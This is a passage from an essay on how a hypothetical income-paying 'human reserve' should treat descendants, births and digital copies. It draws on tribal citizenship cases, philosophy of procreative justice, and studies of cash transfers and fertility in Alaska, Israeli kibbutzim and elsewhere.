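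The Muscogee (Creek) Nation Supreme Court ruled for them in July 2025, in *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Grayson and Kennedy* (2025). The board had argued that the nation could still change its rules because the treaty contained no words such as "forever". The court answered that the treaty covered "descendants" and set no end to their rights. A federal lawyer's 1941 opinion had supported dropping the Freedmen, but the court rejected the argument based on it because only Congress could cancel the treaty's terms and had not done so. The court struck the words "by blood" from the citizenship rule, which opened the nation to descendants of people on either roll.

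The Cherokee Nation had been through a similar dispute. Its voters amended their constitution in 2007 to exclude about 2,800 Freedmen descendants. A federal court ruled in 2017 that the 1866 treaty entitled Freedmen descendants to citizenship. In 2021, the Cherokee Nation Supreme Court removed the words "by blood" from the nation's laws.

In both cases, a majority tried to narrow a class after a promise to keep it open. The promise prevailed because it mentioned descendants and was in a treaty that ordinary members could not repeal by voting. If the founders of a human reserve want to protect people who later upload, or children born to them, they would be wise to name them in its founding document. Future members would have every incentive to read a vague promise to "humanity" narrowly.

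Grayson and Kennedy won in the Muscogee court, which then denied a rehearing, but a year later they still had no citizenship cards. In July 2026 they sued the principal chief, David Hill, and the citizenship board in federal court (Williams, 2026, *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit to gain*). Hill asked the court to dismiss the case that autumn, arguing that only a constitutional amendment and legislation could grant Freedmen citizenship, according to Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship*.

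Delay would also be expensive in a reserve that paid an income. In Ruth's class of 1,000, where each share is worth $120,000 a year, the reserve would owe $840,000 to someone whom officials wrongly kept out for seven years. The other members could easily afford that, at about $840 each. If officials had wrongly kept out 500 people for as long, the debt would be $420 million, or three and a half years of the reserve's entire income. The trustees would do better to set money aside for disputed claims while the courts decide them.

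## Should everyone or only the parents bear the cost of a birth?

The Osage Nation could enroll thousands of new citizens without taking money from anyone, because citizenship did not come with a headright. If a human reserve gives every newborn a share, that share comes equally from all members under pooled dilution, or from the parents under parental dilution.

Suppose two couples, the Adlers and the Bells, are the only members of a class that holds 100 units, with 25 for each person. The Adlers then have six children and the Bells have none. Under pooled dilution, each of the ten people holds 10 units, so the Bells' combined share falls from 50 to 20 while the Adler household's rises from 50 to 80. Under parental dilution, the Bells keep their 50 units and the eight Adlers divide the other 50, which gives them 6.25 each.

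Even under pooled dilution, the Adlers bear half the cost of each birth because their class is so small, but they would bear almost none of it in a large class. In Ruth's class of 1,000, where each member receives $120,000 a year, a newborn would cost each existing member about $120. The parents would lose $240 between them, and their child would receive $119,880. Under parental dilution, the parents and one child would instead have $80,000 each. With two children, each family member would have $60,000, the amount a human needs to live, and a third child would leave all five with less than that.

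### Dividing by head or by branch

People who write wills face a similar choice. Suppose a grandmother outlives both her children, one of whom had six children and the other only one. If her will divides the estate per capita (by head), each of the seven grandchildren gets a seventh. If it divides the estate per stirpes (by branch), the only child gets half and the six cousins get a twelfth each. Pooled dilution works like per capita division, and parental dilution works like per stirpes division, with each couple as the root of a branch.

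Estates are often divided by branch of the family, so grandchildren with more siblings get smaller shares, and few people think this wrongs them. But a legacy usually adds to what the heirs already live on, while a reserve might be all that its members have. A grandmother could also have left everything to charity.

Parental dilution also raises a problem that wills avoid, because living parents can have more children after the first has received a share. The Adler children are born one at a time, and after the first birth, the parents and the baby hold 16.67 each. If each later child splits only the parents' remaining shares equally with them, the eldest keeps 16.67 and the youngest gets 2.19. To give everyone in the family 6.25, the society would have to take back more than 60% of the eldest child's share as the others were born.

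### Why parents might owe the child's share

The philosopher Eric Rakowski wrote the best-known defence of making parents bear the cost. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, quotes his remark that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". When two people have a child, by choice or through carelessness, Rakowski asks what right they have to make everyone else accept less after resources have been justly divided.

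Paula Casal and Andrew Williams reach a similar conclusion from Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality. Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who auction an island's resources so that what each person takes reflects what the others give up. If the Bells have to help pay for the Adlers' children, the Adlers no longer meet the full cost of the life they chose. Casal and Williams allow that this may not hold when the children also benefit other people.

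*Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne 2009) distinguishes people who come into existence through natural forces alone from people whom somebody creates. It starts from left-libertarianism, the view that people own themselves while natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. In one example, ten people hold 90 units, or 9 each, until natural forces bring 20 more people into existence. Everyone's fair share then falls to 3, as it would under pooled dilution.

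In Steiner and Vallentyne's other example, two people hold 30 units each and one of them deliberately creates a third person. The creator must hand over all 30. They compare the creator to someone who uses up 20 of his own units and then asks for half of what remains. He had a right to an equal share at the start, and spending some of it doesn't entitle him to a new one.

This is much harsher than parental dilution. The Adlers would owe each of their six children 25 units, or 150 in all, but they have only 50, which would provide for two children if they gave up everything. Steiner and Vallentyne make everyone else responsible for what parents cannot provide, so the Bells would have to help the other four. If the Adlers kept nothing and the two Bells and six children divided the 100 units equally, each would hold 12.5, half of what each Bell started with.

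The Adlers might be able to avoid this by saving first, though saving would not help with a reserve of stars. Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* quotes an example from Bruce Ackerman, who also defends making parents pay. A million space travellers with a million grains of manna may have two million children, provided they invest well enough to have two million grains ready when the children grow up. The Adlers would need 200 units to give everyone in the family 25. At 2% a year, their 50 units would grow to 200 in about 70 years, which might not seem long to people who live for centuries.

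Steiner and Vallentyne hold that dead people have no rights, so whatever the Bells still own when they die returns to the common pool. If the eight Adlers are then the only members, each share would double from 6.25 to 12.5 units. But the Bells' units would not return to the pool if the Bells gave them away before dying, or if they never died.

### Do the Bells have a right to keep 25 units?

Elford thinks these arguments conflate two reasons for holding people responsible for their choices. One is that it can be fair for people's own choices to leave them worse off than others. The other is that people can have a claim against others imposing certain costs on them. The difference matters for the Bells because under pooled dilution everybody has 10 units, so the Bells are poorer than before but no poorer than anyone else. They cannot complain of inequality. They have to show that they were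 entitled to keep their 25 units, which again raises the question of whether the founders ever owned the whole reserve.

Olsaretti rejects making parents bear the whole cost, partly because people would then have a claim to their fair share against their own parents but, ideally, not against their fellow citizens. Childless people would also owe nothing to future generations and could use up their portion of the planet as they liked.

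*My Child Whose Emissions* (Olsaretti 2025) also argues against treating a child as a form of overconsumption. People who overconsume exceed their own fair carbon budgets, which is wrong in a wide range of circumstances. Having a child is wrong, if it ever is, only when the parents have weighty reasons to make up for what others fail to do. Comparing the creation of a person to using up 20 units has a similar weakness, because burned units are gone, whereas a child's units go to a person who needs them. The Bells could answer that they lose the same amount either way. That is true, but a child has a claim to food, and burning the units would meet no such claim.

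The cost of a birth could also fall on a group larger than the parents but smaller than everyone. John Rawls thought that if two peoples started out equal and one became poorer by choosing policies that led to larger families, the other would not owe it a transfer. A reserve could similarly give each country a fixed portion, so that a birth reduced only the shares of the child's compatriots. But a child's share would then depend on the country's birth rate, over which the child has even less control than the parents.

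### What do other people gain from a child?

The usual argument for sharing the cost is that everyone benefits from children. Olsaretti (2015), in *Justice and the costs of children*, begins by observing that every society depends on people having and raising them. Today's children will later fund pensions and work in hospitals. *Are Children Public Goods?* (2005) describes how the economist Nancy Folbre answers people who compare having a child to getting a pet by asking whether their golden retriever will pay for their Social Security. A childless person who relies on today's children without helping to raise them therefore seems to be free riding.

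Casal and Williams object that parents don't generally regard having children as a loss overall, so it is unclear why anyone should compensate them. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, answers with the example of a town of 100 people, ten of whom protect it from a threat. Each of the ten loses 10 units by doing so, and everyone in the town receives 11. The ten therefore gain 1 unit each overall, while the other 90 gain 11 each. The ten are glad they did it, but the other 90 are still taking advantage of them.

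In *Children as Public Goods?* (2013), Olsaretti develops a further argument that she thinks is stronger than the usual one. It is based on "socialised goods", benefits that a society's own institutions spread among its members. For example, a universal pension gives childless people a claim on what other people's children produce. If the law shares out the benefits of children in this way, parents can reasonably ask for the costs to be shared too.

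She also thinks that examples like the Adlers and the Bells mislead because the units seem to come from nowhere. Most of what people divide in real life is the product of cooperation, and cooperation continues only because people raise children. If the Bells' 25 units came from the work of other people's children, they would be complaining that parents had benefited them less than they might have, which Olsaretti doesn't consider an injustice.

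Suppose that AI systems and robots produce everything the class consumes. The sixth Adler child will pay no taxes, build no houses and nurse nobody. Folbre expected ageing baby boomers to need to hire young people for tasks such as debugging computers and helping them into wheelchairs, but machines could do both. The argument from pensions no longer applies, because the child produces nothing for others to share. A reserve of stars is also very close to manna, since nobody made it, so Olsaretti's complaint about simple examples has little force against it. A fund of AI earnings is different, because earlier generations built the AI and wrote much of what it learned from. But that creates a debt to the people who raised those generations, not to the Adlers for raising children now.

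Births would still have some benefits, because new people could be friends, spouses, rivals and audiences for anyone who prefers humans in those roles. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly counts children as public goods partly because of their effects on culture and on the welfare of future people. Younger members could serve on juries, watch over the trustees and maintain the skills people would need if the machines failed. Without births, the class would eventually die out, since even people who never aged could die in accidents.

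These benefits are real, but most of them require only that there be enough children. Two children would replace the Adlers, and in a class of billions a sixth would add little to the survival of the class or the supply of jurors. In the two-couple example, pooled dilution takes 30 of the Bells' 50 units, so the Adlers' children would have to be worth that much to the Bells to make up for the loss. Shields (2025), in *Children as public goods at what cost*, argues that what childless people must contribute is limited even if children are public goods. Without human labour, they would owe much less, perhaps enough to share the cost of replacing the population but not of increasing it many times over.

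Felix Westeren argues that societies should subsidize having and raising children because a good life is good in itself, a reason that does not depend on labour. The sixth child's life may be as good as the first's, so this reason does not weaken as families grow. But if digital minds can also have good lives, it is a poor argument for human births in particular, because a society that wanted as many good lives as possible would pay for 120 digital minds instead of one baby.

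### Could the child pay?

Tomlin suggests that the child could also be charged. In his example, Fred and Wilma have a daughter, Pebbles, and their childless neighbours wonder whether they have to help. He points out that Pebbles benefits most from being raised. She did not agree to pay for it, but a baby cannot agree to anything. He compares her to people rescued from a machine that has taken away their ability to choose. It seems reasonable to ask them afterwards to help pay for the rescue. But a hairdresser who cut their hair while they were unconscious could not charge them, because the haircut was not essential and could have waited.

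Tomlin thinks his argument holds even though the parents created the child's need, as long as parents do not harm children by creating them. If Bart knocks Lisa out, he should pay her hospital bill even though she benefits from the treatment. But if he dives into a dangerous river to save her from drowning, he need not pay the bill, even though she would not need a hospital bed if he had let her drown. Tomlin also thinks the argument would probably work best as a way of dividing the cost between parents and child.

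His proposal concerns the cost of raising a child, which he and Olsaretti both distinguish from the cost of having another adult with a claim to resources. A long life would make the cost of raising a child easy to repay. If Pebbles costs $60,000 a year until she is 18, the total is $1.08 million, which she could repay over 200 years at $5,400 a year without interest. But if she has no wages, she cannot pay for her own share of the reserve, because the only money she could use is the share itself.

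### The child with five siblings

Under parental dilution, each Adler child has 6.25 units. An only child whose parents also started with 50 units would have 16.67, though neither child chose how many siblings to have. After five generations of this pattern, the descendant of only children would have about 135 times as much as the descendant of families with six children, if nobody died and everyone married into a family the same size as their own.

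Fairness Foundation's *Is it fair to remove the two-child limit on benefits?* makes a similar objection to a British rule that withheld some benefits for third and later children. It says the rule harmed all the children in larger families, including the first two, in a way that seems morally arbitrary. It also cites a 2023 poll in which a majority supported the limit, so the public may find this kind of inequality less objectionable than philosophers do.

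The Bells could reply that pooled dilution also makes children depend on other people's choices. An only child born to the Bells would get 9.09 units because the Adlers had six children. But everyone would then have the same amount, so no child would be poorer than another because of the family they were born into.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, suggests a way to answer both sides. He thinks a child's rights should not be worth more because the parents are rich. Everyone therefore has a duty to promote equality for the child, and the parents have a separate duty to compensate other people for the cost. In a reserve, the class would pay the child and then charge the parents. If the parents could not pay, the other members would cover the cost and the child would still receive the money.

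### Floors, contributions and child entitlements

Suppose a person needs 8 units to live. The class could guarantee that amount in two ways. It could make parents provide for their children first, then top up any family with less than 8 units per person. Or all the adults could contribute equally to give each child 8 units, and the parents would then share whatever they had left above 8 with their children.

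| Rule | Each Bell | Each Adler, parent or child | Taken from the Bells together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled dilution | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Parental dilution | 25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Parents pay first, class tops up to 8 | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| Class pays 8 per child, parents add more | 13 | 9.25 | 24 |

The top-up takes less from the Bells, but parents whose family is already large give up nothing for another child. The Adlers can support four children without help and stay above the floor. The fifth child brings them down to it, and the sixth takes 8 units from the Bells and none from the Adlers. With a ninth child, the Bells would fall below the floor too. A class can guarantee a minimum only while it has few enough members for the pool to cover them all.

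The shared payment looks better in a large class. In Ruth's, the other members would each pay about $60 a year per child to provide that child with $60,000, and the parents would share equally with their children the $120,000 a year the couple has left after their own living costs. An only child would then have about $100,000 a year and a child with five siblings about $75,000, compared with $80,000 and $30,000 under parental dilution. The gap between large and small families would be much smaller, nobody would go hungry, and each birth would take about half as much from the other members as under pooled dilution. Large families would still cost the class more in total, but parents would bear a noticeable part of the cost of each child.

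A third option is to give every person one transferable child entitlement. In 1964, the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in licences to have children. In a reserve, an entitlement could instead give one newborn a full share at everyone's expense. A couple who wanted two children would use their own two entitlements, and a couple who wanted more would have to buy extra entitlements from people who wanted fewer.

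The Adlers and Bells have four entitlements between them. If the Adlers used only their own two, all six people would hold 16.67 units each. If they also bought the Bells' two and had four children, all eight people would hold 12.5 units each before any payment between the couples. The Bells would together lose 8.33 units by selling, so they would want at least 4.17 for each entitlement. Buying the entitlements makes the Adlers pay for their larger family, while every child whose birth is covered receives a full share. If each person can add only one new member, each generation is no larger than the last, and the class grows steadily instead of exponentially.

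The fifth and sixth Adler children have no entitlement. Refusing them any share would punish them for being born late, so the reserve would still need a floor and a way to charge the parents. Poor members might also sell their entitlements at 20 and regret it at 40. Letting them buy an entitlement back at the original price could reduce that risk, but someone would have to keep spare ones for them. Tradable entitlements therefore work better alongside the floor and the parental contribution than in place of them.

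### Should births and copies follow the same rule?

Under the division rule, Omar's nine copies have to live on his one share. Pooled dilution would give each of the six Adler children a new share. An upload might reasonably ask why someone who makes copies has to support them entirely from his own share, while parents give up almost nothing from theirs.

Vallentyne's argument for charging parents nearly connects the two cases. He says that if parents did not have to cover such costs, someone could create "millions through cloning", all with lives barely worth living. The clones would have the same claims to equality as everyone else, and meeting those claims would impoverish the whole society. Digital copies fit this argument better than biological clones, which still have to grow up. But the argument shows only that somebody must be liable when people create enormous numbers of claimants.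 A society could accept that and still share the cost of a couple's first two children.

The best reason to treat births and copies differently is that copying can be much faster. Six births take several years, so the members have time to change the rules if families grow too large. Even a limit of one entitlement per person would not slow copying enough. If each new copy could use its entitlement to make another after ten minutes, one upload would become 145 in a day. An upload that agreed to make only one copy, and to wait 30 years before making it, would add to the population no faster than a human parent with one entitlement.

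A rule that made every creator share their own income with those they create would affect families and uploads very differently, because children cost far more to support than digital copies. On two shares of $120,000, two biological parents can support themselves and either two children or 240 digital copies. The same rule that leaves copies comfortable would push a family with three children below what it needs. This is a good reason for the class to pay the floor for each child while expecting people who make copies to pay for those copies.

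A copy's similarity to its maker is a weaker reason to treat copies differently from babies. Omar's copies remember agreeing to the terms, which a baby has not done, but copies grow less like their maker over time. Similarity also cannot explain why a mind that engineers design from scratch should get no share.

Reproductive liberty protects births more clearly than it protects copying. Olsaretti assumes that people have a right to choose whether to have children, and that making children prohibitively expensive can violate that right, as coercion would. Forcibly stopping a woman from giving birth would mean interfering with her body, while stopping an upload from copying itself might only mean restricting its computer. An upload could reply that copying is the only way it can reproduce. If so, it may have a claim to be allowed a successor, but not to create a million of them or to make other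 people pay.

Consistency does require the same exceptions for people who did not choose to reproduce. Vallentyne says that someone who bears a child after rape, or who is cloned against their will, has no special duty to pay for the resulting child. The duty belongs to whoever voluntarily brought the child into existence, which can include fertility doctors and people who arrange a surrogate pregnancy. If a clinic uses a man's stored sperm without his permission, he should therefore keep his whole share, just as Omar should if a thief runs his scan.

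## Do per-person entitlements raise birth rates?

If parents control their children's shares, pooled dilution may lead people to have more children. In Ruth's class of 1,000, a birth would leave the household $59,640 a year better off, after the child's living costs and the small fall in the parents' own payments. The other members would each lose too little to have much reason to object to any particular birth. Parental dilution would remove the household's gain.

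A study of Finland's basic income experiment, *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (2025), distinguishes two possible effects of cash payments. A share that people receive whether or not they have children has an income effect, because they can afford more of everything, possibly including children. A share that arrives with a child also has an incentive effect, because it lowers the cost of raising that child. A reserve with open descent would have both effects.

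Researchers also have to work out whether a payment leads to more births or only to earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 women turn 30 each year and each has her only child at that age. A new payment persuades younger women to have that child at 28. For two years, the 28-year-olds and the 30-year-olds both have babies, so births double. Births then return to 1,000 a year, and no woman has had more children than she would have had without the payment.

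### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund is the closest existing thing to a reserve with open descent. In 1982, after the Supreme Court struck down larger dividends for longer-term residents, the state began paying every resident the same amount. Babies qualify, and their parents usually claim the money for them.

Alaska's annual dividend was $1,702 per person in 2024. If it stayed at that level, a child would receive about $30,600 by the age of 18. The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 on a child born in 2015, so the dividend would cover roughly an eighth of the cost. If the state's total payout is fixed, a new baby reduces every other recipient's dividend by about a quarter of a cent a year.

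In *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2020) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before 1982. In the published version, they estimate that the dividend added 11.3 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 between 1982 and 1988, an increase of about 13%. Births to teenagers did not rise and abortions did not fall, which suggests that couples planned the extra births.

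The size of Alaska's dividend varies with the fund's investments. Cowan and Douds (2022) used this variation in *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility* and found that births rose one and two years after larger payments. Two average payments instead of two minimum ones would raise the rate by 8%, from about 80 to 86.5 births per 1,000 women. The effect was largest for first births and among disadvantaged people. But Douds told an interviewer, in Jilani's *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?*, that the researchers could be sure only that people became parents sooner, not that Alaskans would have more children in total.

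Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, had enough data to address that question, with survey records from 1976 to 2025 that included about 250,000 observations of Alaskan women and 17 million overall. For each generation and age group, they compared the change in Alaska's birth rate with the change elsewhere. They then separated the part of the difference that varied with a woman's age, which reflects when she has children, from the part that varied with her year of birth, which reflects how many she has altogether.

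Much of the increase came from women having children earlier. Relative to its average effect, the dividend raised births among women in their early twenties and reduced them among women in their mid-thirties. Women born in the late 1960s, who could receive it for most of their childbearing years, had about 0.1 more children each. For women born since about 1980, the estimated effect is close to zero, though many of them may still have children.

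This result depends on the assumption that the dividend shifted the timing of births in the same way for every generation. Luo and Zhou tested for a steady change across generations and found none. They also had only six years of pre-dividend data, from a period when workers were moving to Alaska to build the oil pipeline, so the comparison with other states could be inaccurate. Still, 0.1 children is a more useful figure for a reserve than the 13% rise in the early years, because it measures lasting growth in the number of claimants.

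If nobody dies, having children earlier dilutes each member's share somewhat, even if couples don't have more children. A class that starts with 1,000 founders and in which every couple has two children would have 11,000 members after 300 years if a new generation arrived every 30 years, and 13,000 if one arrived every 25.

### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began paying its members part of its casino profits in 1996. In *Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians*, Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner (2023) counted conceptions that led to live births in each month from 1990 to 2006. They used births to white women in the same three counties, who received no payments, to account for other local influences on birth rates.

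Cherokee women aged 20 or over normally had about 9.4 such conceptions a month. The number rose by 1.74 one month after a payment and by 1.60 three months after. Over 20 payments, that makes about 67 extra births. The researchers report an 18% increase, but this applies only to the months in which births rose. Over the whole decade of payments, the increase is about 6%. The researchers could not tell whether these women went on to have larger families.

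Children's payments went into a trust until the child finished high school or turned 21, so a baby brought the household no immediate cash. The women were probably responding to their own payments, so this is mainly evidence about the income effect. It also suggests that locking up children's shares would not prevent every extra birth, though no study has compared the same payments with and without a trust.

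Growing up with the payments may have had the opposite effect on timing. Bustos, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Family cash transfers in childhood and birthing persons and birth outcomes later*, studied 6,805 births in the same counties. Cherokee mothers were 0.15 years older when they gave birth for each additional year of payments during their childhood, which would be about a year and a half for ten years of payments. An income for life could therefore bring births forward among the founders and delay them among their children.

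### When kibbutzim stopped sharing the cost of children

Israel's kibbutzim offer a better test of pooled dilution, because their members once shared nearly the whole cost of every child. A kibbutz is a collective community whose members traditionally gave it all their income and received equal support, so parents lost no income by working less. The kibbutz paid for children's food, clothing, medical care and education, and gave larger families larger homes.

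After a financial crisis in the 1980s, many kibbutzim could no longer afford this. Between 1996 and 2005, 166 of the 259 began paying members different wages and moved much of the cost of children to parents. In *Changing the Cost of Children and Fertility*, Ebenstein, Hazan and Simhon (2014) compared women from different kibbutzim who were aged 25 to 40 in 1995, and followed them until 2008. They estimated that the change reduced lifetime fertility by 0.59 children per woman, or 0.65 in the published version of the paper.

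Free riding is a plausible explanation, because the link between a kibbutz's wealth and its birth rate was strongest in large kibbutzim. Parents in a small community bear more of the cost of their own child, as the Adlers did, and their neighbours may be quicker to complain. In a protected class of billions, neither of these would discourage parents from having more children.

The estimate probably reflects changes in income as well as the price of children. The researchers used wealth to predict which kibbutzim would make the change, because rich ones were much less likely to. They found no link between wealth and fertility before the crisis, which makes it less likely that richer communities just had larger families. But members of poor kibbutzim also faced lower and less certain incomes after the crisis. Fertility fell most among people with the least earning power, who had the most to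 lose from unequal wages.

An earlier version of the research, Hazan, Simhon and Ebenstein's *Raising the Financial Costs of Children and Fertility Responses*, found a fall of only 6–15%. Because the cost to parents had risen so much, the three economists concluded at the time that money might matter less to decisions about having children than people generally think. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, even in the case most like a reserve.

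### Child subsidies in other countries

Governments often pay parents directly. Hart and Galloway (2023), in *Universal Transfers, Tax Breaks and Fertility*, report that nearly 90% of children in Europe and Central Asia receive some kind of unconditional cash transfer. Most of the money comes from taxpayers in general, so parents receive each payment while others bear most of its cost, as under pooled dilution.

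In 1988, Quebec introduced a bonus that paid families up to $8,000 after a birth, with the largest payments for third and later children. Kevin Milligan (*Quebec's Baby Bonus*, 2002) estimated that births rose by about 12% among families who qualified and by 25% among those who could receive the maximum. He concluded that the programme worked but that each additional birth cost a lot. Even with a 25% increase, the government pays five bonuses for each additional birth, because four of the five births would have happened anyway.

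Researchers disagree about whether Quebec's increase lasted. *Baby Bonus, anyone?* (Malak, Rahman and Yip, 2016) used completed family sizes and found both permanent and temporary effects. Kim found little permanent effect.

In 2007, Spain unexpectedly introduced a payment of €2,500 for each birth. The economist Libertad González found that births rose, partly because fewer women had abortions. In a later study, she and Sofia Trommlerová estimated the lasting increase at about 3%. When the government announced that it would end the payment, births rose by another 4% just before the deadline and then fell by about 6%. A society that announced a closing date for its protected class could expect a similar rise in births before that date, and probably a larger one if a share was worth much more than €2,500.

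Two Israeli studies help separate the effect of a child's price from the effect of income. Alma Cohen, Rajeev Dehejia and Dmitri Romanov followed married women from 1999 to 2005, while the government changed its monthly child allowance. They estimated that an average allowance for an additional child raised fertility by nearly 8%. Older women also responded, which suggests that some families had more children and did not just have them sooner.

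*Adjustments to Reduced Cash Transfers* (Gershoni, Gihleb and colleagues, 2025) instead compares families who lost part of their child allowance with families who did not, where both would receive the same amount for any further child. An Israeli reform cut the allowance for third and later children born after 1 June 2003. In 2004, a mother of four received about $191 a month if her youngest was born in June 2003, or $324 if the child was born in May. On average, affected families lost about $9,200 over more than ten years.

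Arab families responded to the loss of income by having 10% fewer children in total, and fathers worked more. Jewish families faced the same loss but had no fewer children, because many could make up for the lost money by sending their older children to ultra-Orthodox religious schools, which provided free lunches and longer school days.

Results also vary across other countries. A systematic review, *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035* (2025), includes a Polish study in which cash transfers were associated with more births among women in their thirties but fewer among women in their twenties. *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil* (2026) concludes from earlier research that payments linked to the number of children usually raise fertility, while the evidence on unconditional payments is inconclusive. An experiment in Zambia,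 for example, found no significant effect.

### What these effects would do to a reserve

The largest lasting effect in Alaska was about 0.1 children per woman, and the kibbutz estimate is about 0.6. These effects compound over generations. The table applies them to a class whose members never die and marry only within the class, with a new generation every 30 years. It shows each share after 300 years as a percentage of its initial value.

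| Children per couple without the effect | No effect | 0.1 more children | 0.6 more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 22% | 7% |

The birth rate without an entitlement matters as much as the number of births the entitlement adds. If couples would otherwise have an average of 1.5 children, an extra 0.1 raises the class's maximum size from four times its original size to five. An extra 0.6 brings the average to 2.1 children, and the class then has no maximum size. Luo and Zhou cite research finding that two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is too low to replace the population.

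None of these payments came close to the full value of a share in Ruth's class. Alaska's dividend covers a small part of a child's cost, and even the traditional kibbutz only reduced the financial cost to about zero. In Ruth's class, a child would bring in twice what it costs. Economists have hardly any evidence about how ordinary parents behave when every additional child makes them much richer, so extrapolating from a dividend of $1,702 to a share of $120,000 would be guesswork.

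Automated childcare would make past experience an even weaker guide to the reserve's effect on birth rates. Parents now give up sleep, free time and often part of a career, and a subsidy does not replace these. If machines could do the feeding, cleaning and night-time care, parents might have to give up less for another child, even without a payment. Artificial wombs could also remove the burden of pregnancy.

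The kibbutzim offer weak evidence against a population explosion. Until the late 1960s, their children lived together in nurseries and group houses, so parents had much less daily work. Yet Ebenstein and colleagues report that kibbutz women had only about 0.45 more children than women in Israeli cities. Most people apparently wanted a few children, not as many as the community would support. But kibbutz parents did not profit from having a large family, and their neighbours might have disapproved of one. People might respond quite differently if AI systems or their owners paid them to have children.

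### Fixed population dates in climate policy

The same worry came up about proposals to give everyone an equal right to emit greenhouse gases. If each country's allowance rose with its population, governments would have less reason to slow population growth and might even encourage it. Several writers suggested ways to keep equal rights without rewarding births.

Michael Grubb, who works on energy policy, proposed around 1990 that countries receive allowances only for their adults, so a birth would not increase a country's allowance for about two decades. The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposed basing allowances on each country's 1990 population, so that later births would never increase them. In his book *One World* (2002), Peter Singer considered using the population at a fixed date, but noted that this would be hard on countries with many young people about to have children. He suggested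 using the United Nations' forecasts of future population instead.

Suppose two countries each have 100 million people in 1990 and together may emit 200 million units a year. Forecasters expect the older country to stay the same size and the younger one to reach 150 million by 2050. If they split the total in proportion to their 1990 populations, each country gets 100 million units, which in 2050 is 1 unit per person in the older country and 0.67 in the younger. If they split it in proportion to their forecast 2050 populations, the younger country gets 120 million units and the older one 80 million, or 0.8 per person in both. With that split, people in the younger country get 0.92 each if its population reaches only 130 million, and 0.71 if it reaches 170 million.

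A human reserve could copy any of these rules. Grubb's rule would resemble a share that begins at 18, but the class would have to support children in some other way. Jamieson's would give each country a fixed portion, as Rawls's view might. That is less harsh than a closed founding cohort, because a country could still give newborns part of its portion.

However, these proposals were meant to influence governments, while couples decide whether to have children. A fixed national total protects other countries from dilution, but each birth would still reduce the share of everyone in the parents' country. To influence couples, the government would have to use persuasion or coercion, or make parents bear the loss themselves, which raises the question of fairness to children in large families.

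Forecasts would also be much less reliable for people who lived for centuries. The United Nations can estimate births in 2050 partly because it knows how many girls are alive now and at what ages women usually have children. Nobody knows how many children a healthy 200-year-old would want. If the forecast were too low, some people would receive smaller shares because of a mistake made before they were born.

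### Could large families take over the class?

Even if most people ignored the payments, a small group that kept having large families could eventually make up most of an open class. Garrett Hardin made this argument in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), where he argued that appeals for voluntary limits on family size would fail because those who refused would have more children and pass on their attitude. He also argued that a welfare state that guarantees support to every child removes the limit a family's own resources would otherwise place on its size.

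Suppose 10 of a class's 1,000 founders belong to a community where couples have four children, while all other couples have two. Everyone marries within their own group, and a new generation arrives every 30 years. The result depends on how many of the community's children also have four. In the table, the rest leave and have two.

| Children who follow their parents | Community's part of births after 10 generations | All births in that generation | Community's part after 20 generations |
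|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91% | 11,230 | More than 99.9% |
| Three-quarters | 27% | 2,133 | 49% |
| Half | 1% | 1,100 | 1% |

If every child follows the parents, the community goes from 1% of births to a large majority in 300 years. If half do, each couple has two children who stay, so the community never grows. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues showed more generally in 2022 that inherited fertility is not enough by itself to make a population grow in the long run. High-fertility couples must also have, on average, more than two children who have large families themselves.

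Family size usually passes only weakly from parents to children. The demographer Michael Murphy found that in modern rich countries, the correlation between the number of children people have and the number their parents had is usually about 0.1 to 0.2. If the average family has two children and the relationship is equally strong across family sizes, someone from a family of six could expect to have about 2.4 to 2.8 children. Those children's families would be closer still to the average size. Genes, upbringing and income could all contribute to the correlation, so it does not show that a taste for large families is mainly genetic.

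Close-knit religious communities can pass on high fertility much more reliably. The Amish, a North American Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years, almost entirely through births. Gershoni and colleagues report that ultra-Orthodox Jews rose from about 6% of Israel's population in 2003 to 13% in 2022. If they kept growing at the same rate relative to other Israelis, they would become a majority around 2065.

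A group's fertility can change quickly in either direction. *Private and Social Incentives for Fertility* (Manski and Mayshar, 2003) reports that ultra-Orthodox women of European descent or born in Israel went from about three children each to about six. Over the same period, completed fertility fell sharply among Jews of Middle Eastern and North African descent and among most Arab groups. Someone who used family sizes from before these changes to predict which Israeli groups would have high fertility could have chosen the wrong ones. Manski and Mayshar think private wishes, pressure to conform and the country's child allowances may together explain the pattern.

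Cutting payments might not stop such a community from growing. After the 2003 reform, Jewish families who lost money became about 4% more likely to send their primary-school-age children to ultra-Orthodox schools. Boys in these families were later more likely to marry by 20 and have a child before 22. A community that supports its own members can become more attractive when the state pays less, so a reserve that cut payments to large families might push some of them towards the groups that have the most children.

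Long lives would also make population growth depend less on whether children inherit their parents' desire for children. Someone who stayed fertile for a thousand years and had a child every 20 years would have 50 children, even if none of them wanted any of their own. A limit on how many full shares each person could add would restrain both that parent and a fast-growing community.

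## Could AI systems or their owners produce humans to capture shares?

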